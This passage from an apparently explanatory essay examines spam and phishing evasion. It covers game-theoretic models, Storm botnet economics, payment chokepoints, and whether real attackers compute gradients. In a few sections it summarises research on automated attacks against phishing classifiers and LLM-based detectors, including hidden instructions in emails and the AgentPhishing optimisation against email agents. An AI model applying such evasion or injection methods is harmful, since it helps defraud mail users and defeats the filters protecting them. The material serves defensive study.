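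A defender can still benefit from modeling people's incentives, even if people don't respond to them perfectly. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning (2020)* reports a field experiment in Kenya in which a phone app paid people according to how they used their phones. Decision rules that accounted for how hard manipulation was did substantially better than standard machine learning.

### Handing the job to a machine

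Ke and colleagues assumed that evading filters was mostly manual work, and they knew of no general tool for it. Such tools now exist. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails (2025)*, an automated attack on five phishing classifiers succeeded between 38% and 97% of the time. It used about 70 to 140 queries per message and altered between 6% and 25% of the words. The classifiers and messages differed from those in the human experiment, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a program can keep trying after two failures, when a person may lose interest. The attack's changes were often easy to undo, however. When the researchers cleaned up the text first, the logistic regression classifier correctly classified 406 of the 431 messages it had misclassified.

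A language model might combine this persistence with better writing. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, measured how close language models come to the theory's best response in five settings, including hiring and loans but not spam. They asked three OpenAI models to advise 1,000 simulated people in each setting. The models didn't see the decision rule, while the theoretical response used information about it.

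In hiring, following GPT-5's advice raised the average score by 0.312, compared with 0.273 for the theoretical response. The theoretical response also accounts for the effort required, so it doesn't maximize the score. In law school admissions the two gains were almost equal, at 0.083 and 0.081. In loan applications, which had the most features, the theoretical response gained 0.095 and GPT-5's advice only 0.002. The models usually spread effort more evenly across features than the theoretical response does, much as Ebrahimi and colleagues' participants did. So a language model that can't see the rule isn't necessarily an optimal attacker, and the average score can hide large differences in what it changes.

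The available measurements for email are success rates. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models (2025)* tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 as phishing detectors. They reached 95% accuracy, but attacks that refined the wording, hid instructions in the email or switched language succeeded 10% to 40% of the time. These rates don't show whether attacks that took less effort would have worked as well.

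*AgentPhishing (2026)* describes an attacker closer to the one in the theory. An optimisation program tunes a phishing generator's instructions separately against each of six email agents based on language models. Half of the score it tries to raise depends on avoiding detection, and most of the rest on getting the agent to comply. The score includes no penalty for departing from an ideal message, so the program's aim differs from that of Lowd and Meek's attacker. But like that attacker, and unlike most of the people in these experiments, it adjusts systematically to the filter it faces.

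## What is known of real spammers and working filters

The game models penalize the spammer for each word she changes, or for the squared distance between the old message and the new one, but neither penalty was derived from a real spammer's financial records. A few research groups have infiltrated working spam operations, and their figures suggest that the models penalize the wrong thing.

### What one campaign earned

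In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale by infiltrating Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Some of the infected machines, called workers, sent the spam, and others, called proxies, relayed orders to them. The researchers ran eight proxies and rewrote the orders they relayed so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. They then counted visitors, excluding the automated crawlers that security researchers use to inspect suspicious links.

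One campaign advertised a pharmacy. Another used fake electronic postcards to ask people to run a program. The real version of that program would have added their computers to the Storm botnet.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
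| People who tried to buy, or ran the program | 28 | 316 |

One pharmacy message in 12.4 million led to an attempted purchase, and the 28 orders came to $2,731.88 over 26 days. The site showed an error page at checkout, so nobody knows how many buyers would have paid. With so few orders, the true rate could be a third lower or almost 50% higher by chance alone. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they saw about 1.5% of the Storm botnet, which would mean the whole pharmacy campaign brought in around $7,000 a day. They warned against applying their rates to other campaigns.

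The postcard campaign succeeded about 47 times as often per message, but each success was an infected machine. The same botnet therefore produced two different kinds of payoff, and a model that assigns a single value to delivery would have to average them.

The researchers also added their own test addresses to the mailing lists. About 1 in 14,600 of the pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail, about 1 in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail, which was the most common domain on Storm's lists, with 8.5% of all addresses. In the small spam game, a strict enough filter made the spammer give up, but these spammers kept writing to a provider that seems to have stopped nearly everything, probably because removing its addresses would have saved them almost nothing.

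If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 pharmacy messages would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of them would have had to produce a visit to account for the traffic. That is hard to believe, so most visitors must have had weaker filters or opened the message in a spam folder. A good filter can therefore protect its own users without reducing the spammer's income much. The models, however, have only one learner, and its filter determines all of the spammer's income.

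### The price of a changed word

Each of Storm's workers received a template with gaps and lists of words to fill them, and generated a different message for every address. According to Kanich and colleagues, content filters had forced spammers to build such systems. Once somebody has written the template, generating more variations takes no extra work.

Other costs are easier to price. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) reported that infected computers sold for $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia and about $200 per thousand in Western countries. Kanich and colleagues put the price of hiring someone to send spam at just under $80 per million messages. Rao and Reiley (2012) later estimated $20 to $50 per million in *The Economics of Spam*, whose conclusion is quoted in the magazine article *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*. The table compares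 all of these prices with Storm's pharmacy sales on the same scale.

| Item | Dollars per million messages |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy sales | 7.86 |
| The spammer's share, at a 50% commission | 3.93 |
| An hour of rewriting at $20 | 0.06 |
| Replacing infected machines in Asia | 0.45 to 0.90 |
| Replacing infected machines in Western countries | 18 |
| Hiring someone to send the spam, 2008 estimate | just under 80 |
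| Hiring someone to send the spam, 2012 estimate | 20 to 50 |

The rewriting row is an invented example that spreads one hour's wages over the 348 million messages in the sample. The rows on infected machines assume that a machine becomes useless after about 11,000 messages, the average number each machine received in the study. Many machines surely lasted longer, so the figures in these two rows are probably too high. The prices also come from different years.

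Even so, losing the machines that send the mail costs the spammer much more than rewriting it. An hour's rewriting costs 1.5% of her share, however many words she changes. Hiring someone else to send the mail would have cost about 20 times what she earned, which is one reason Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves. Another is that the address lists for the pharmacy spam had almost the same mix of domains as those for the mail that spread Storm, which only Storm's owners had a reason to send.

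This doesn't mean that disguising spam is free. The table leaves out the sales lost to a blander message, which a simple formula can include:

profit per million messages = 1,000,000 × d × s × m − c

Here d is the share of messages that reach an inbox, s is the share of those that lead to a sale, m is her commission on a sale, and c is the cost of sending a million messages. A disguise raises d and lowers s. If it doubles d and cuts s by 40%, sales rise by 20%, and she should use it. If it raises d by 50% and halves s, sales fall by 25%.

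The best disguise is the one with the highest d × s, whatever the value of m. In the models that add up a penalty for each change, a spammer with a bigger prize accepts more changes, so the learner has to guess the prize to predict the disguise. With this formula, the prize only determines whether she sends anything, and the learner would instead need to know how much each change hurts sales. The Storm study didn't measure that, because the researchers replaced the links in the spam and left its wording alone.

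### A bottleneck at the bank

A spammer also needs a website, a domain name, a supplier and a way to take payment. Levchenko and colleagues traced all of these. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, had programs visit the sites, and grouped the sites by the business behind them. Then they placed more than 100 orders for drugs, herbal products, copies of luxury goods and software.

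One of their examples began with a Viagra advertisement sent by the Grum botnet. Its link used a Russian domain name, the name server was in China, and the website was in Brazil. A server in Turkey took the order, a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and the pills arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later.

Nearly every link in this chain is easy to replace. A domain name cost under a dollar in bulk, and hosting started at about $30 a month. A single Russian registrar had issued almost 40% of the domains, but hundreds of others could have taken over. Banks were harder to replace. All 76 orders for which the researchers received payment details went through 13 banks, and three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by the amount of spam.

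Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and the researchers found no middleman who could provide one in less than five days. At Storm's estimated income of $7,000 a day, five days without payments would cost $35,000. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months, during which many sellers changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks, and thought a few test purchases could keep the list up to date faster than sellers could open accounts. Someone in the trade later complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm" and that some sellers were lucky to get half their payments through.

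The study covers only spam that sells goods by card, so it leaves out phishing and other frauds that don't need a merchant account. The researchers also assumed that all of a seller's sites used the same bank, although the orders they placed supported this with only two exceptions.

The result is slightly discouraging for spam filters, because they operate at the stage where the spammer has the most alternatives. A game between a filter and a message also leaves out the bank. Rao and Reiley, too, recommended action against payments. They estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the roughly $200 million that spammers and their merchants took in worldwide. In a zero-sum game the two figures would be equal. The income estimate draws on the work of researchers who had infiltrated spam operations, so it doesn't independently confirm the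 income that Kanich and colleagues reported.

### What the spammer can see

Storm's workers reported whether the mail server had accepted the message to each address, but not whether the message then went to the inbox or the spam folder. Hotmail refused most Storm spam at the server, so the operators could see that it had failed. Gmail accepted much of it and then filed it as junk, and the workers reported those messages as delivered.

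Rosenberg and colleagues sort attacks by the information they require. Some need the inner workings of the classifier, others only its confidence in each decision, and the least demanding need only the decision. At Gmail, Storm's automatic reports did not include even the decision. The operators could have checked it by opening test accounts, as the query theorems assume, but nothing in the study indicates whether they did. Hiding the decision this way also has a drawback for honest senders, who get no warning when their messages land in the spam folder.

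Sales give a spammer slow feedback. A spammer would need about 800 sales from each of two wordings to notice that one sells 10% better than the other. Collecting them would take more than three weeks at the estimated rate for the whole botnet, and the filters would have changed by then. Visits are much more frequent, at roughly 27,000 a day, and could reveal a difference of the same size within about a day. But the spammer would first have to recognise the crawlers, which made 87% of the page requests (not counting images) on the researchers' pharmacy site.

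### Looking for attackers who do the mathematics

The attacker in Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game moves each message along the filter's weight vector. For a linear filter, this is the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines how closely such attacks resemble real ones. It presents three case studies, conducted with the help of large companies, and reviews recent papers from leading conferences. The material includes 100 phishing webpages built to evade detection and the entries to a 2021 contest in fooling phishing detectors.

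*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that researchers could not identify any attacker who had used gradients in the real world. Phishers often use simple methods instead. One real phishing page copied Facebook's login form but wrote the name in capitals and in a different font, to confuse software that looks for the logo. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023) describes a talk in which Hyrum Anderson and Kevin Roundy presented 11 evasion tactics that phishers use.

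This evidence is useful but incomplete. A finished webpage doesn't show how it was made, and an attacker who tested it on her own copy of a detector would leave no trace. Even if the 100 pages were a random sample and none involved gradients, up to 3% of all such pages could involve them and a sample of that size could still plausibly contain none. The sample also consisted of webpages rather than emails, and contest entrants may not be criminals.

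*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2023) surveyed people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the access that research papers assume attackers have. It concluded that the papers often give the attacker more information than she could get in practice. A survey like this can establish what a company exposes to outsiders, but not what attackers have found out without the company noticing. Most of the systems it covers also have nothing to do with spam.

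*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) claims that outsiders can't see or readily query the models that detect intruders in computer networks, so the practical attacks are changes that require no knowledge of the model. Spam filters are more exposed because outsiders can test them.

Attackers who don't compute gradients may still do nearly as well as those who do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a case study of Gmail's malware detection, considers the objection that attackers don't compute gradients. Its main attack uses gradients to choose promising changes to a file, tries them, and keeps the best. An attacker without gradients could pick the changes at random and do the rest the same way. She would need more attempts, so the provider's protection depends much more on how many attempts she can make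 than on whether she can compute gradients.

Game models that assume spammers fully know the filter are therefore probably too pessimistic about most spammers. The assumption is more realistic for a large sender who tests every campaign, but none of these studies measured how much spam comes from such senders.

### What working filters rely on

The models mostly describe filters that judge a message by its words. Working filters also use other evidence, starting with the machine that sent the message. Kanich and colleagues compared 40,864 Storm workers with a public blacklist of machines that had sent mail to spam traps, addresses set up only to catch spam. The blacklist included 81% of the workers at some point, and most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders. Those added later typically appeared on it after an hour and a half.

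Most domains accepted less mail from a worker after it appeared on the blacklist. The blacklist may not be the only cause, because filters could have learned to recognise the campaign's text in the meantime. But where a provider refuses a machine's mail, rewording a message won't get it through. The spammer needs another machine, so the row for machines in the cost table matters more than the row for rewriting.

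Authentication adds another such check by letting a mail server verify that a domain's owner has authorised a message. A spammer therefore can't simply use a bank's domain to benefit from its reputation. She can register her own domain, but it starts without a reputation. Complaints from users help providers spot new senders of spam. Fawcett described SpamCop, an early service that received spam forwarded by users and sent complaints to its source.

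The open-source filters combine such evidence with the text. In Rspamd, with the settings described earlier, the word-based test can't add enough points on its own to get a message marked as spam. A spammer who optimises her words perfectly beats only one of many tests, and the others measure things that are harder for her to change.

Fawcett reported that some filters removed the punctuation and invisible code that spammers used to break up suspicious words, then treated these additions as further evidence of spam. This is unusual in a game where each change reduces the spammer's payoff, because the change also raises the spam score it was supposed to lower. The adversary-aware filter of Dalvi and colleagues reaches a similar result by calculation, whereas the filters Fawcett described used rules that people wrote after looking at the spam.

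Providers harden their models against deliberate attacks. Google put a hardened model into use after the Gmail case study in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Hardening a model is different from running an equilibrium filter, though. The documentation of SpamAssassin and Rspamd doesn't describe choosing weights by solving a game, and no large mail provider appears to have announced doing so.

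Providers keep their methods secret, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence. It is still some evidence, because the security games used at Los Angeles airport and by the US air marshals became public even though those organisations also have reasons for secrecy. A provider might also have tried an equilibrium filter, found that frequent retraining worked just as well, and had little reason to write about it.

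### When a machine does the rewriting

Language models can now rewrite the sentences of a message in fluent prose as often as a spammer likes, which can leave a filter with far less repeated text to recognise. Storm was already producing a different text for every address in 2008, but its variations came from word lists, so the messages still shared most of their template. Because spam already varied before language models, a count of the spam they write wouldn't show a provider how much has changed.

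The cost of generating text still matters to spammers who sell cheap goods. Suppose the provider of a language model charges 10 cents per million tokens, or pieces of words, and each message takes 300 tokens. Writing a million separate messages would then cost $30, nearly four times what Storm's pharmacy took in from that many. Writing 1,000 templates and filling in the gaps by the old method would cost 3 cents, so a seller of pills would choose the templates. A fraudster who takes $5,000 from one victim in every million messages could easily afford to have each message written separately.

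The automated attack on phishing classifiers needed roughly a hundred queries per message, which is a lot for a single email but very little for a template sent to millions of people. The attacker in the theorems searches patiently for the best wording, and may therefore resemble a spammer with such a tool more than the people who wrote spam by hand.

Cheap rewriting undermines the models' cost functions. Taken literally, both models then imply that the provider should stop using the text to filter messages. In the earlier example of the Stackelberg game with a linear attacker, a ρ_A of 8 lowered every score by 0.5. If rewriting becomes 100 times cheaper and ρ_A falls to 0.08, the drop is 50, far more than any margin could absorb. In the Nash game with equally weighted messages, the condition for a unique equilibrium requires the learner's ρ_L to rise from 0.125 to 12.5, which forces the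 filter to put very little weight on any word.

That advice follows from assigning the spammer a penalty for each word she changes. Even a spammer who can reword messages freely has to make an offer that somebody will accept, so she can't give up the meaning of the message. Benfield and colleagues' limit on changes in meaning handles this better than a penalty per word, and a provider can use language models to judge meaning too. But the offer itself can change. A fraudster can replace a warning about a bank account with a question about an invoice, which means something quite different and may bring in as much money.

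Rewriting also doesn't help with the rest of the business, such as getting a machine off a blacklist, giving a new domain a good reputation or opening a merchant account. To find out how much it helps, researchers would have to repeat something like the Storm experiment, with a language model rewriting half of a campaign's messages, and compare how many messages from each half reach an inbox and how many sales they produce. If the rewritten half reached more inboxes but sold no more, the spammer would have gained nothing from getting past the filter.
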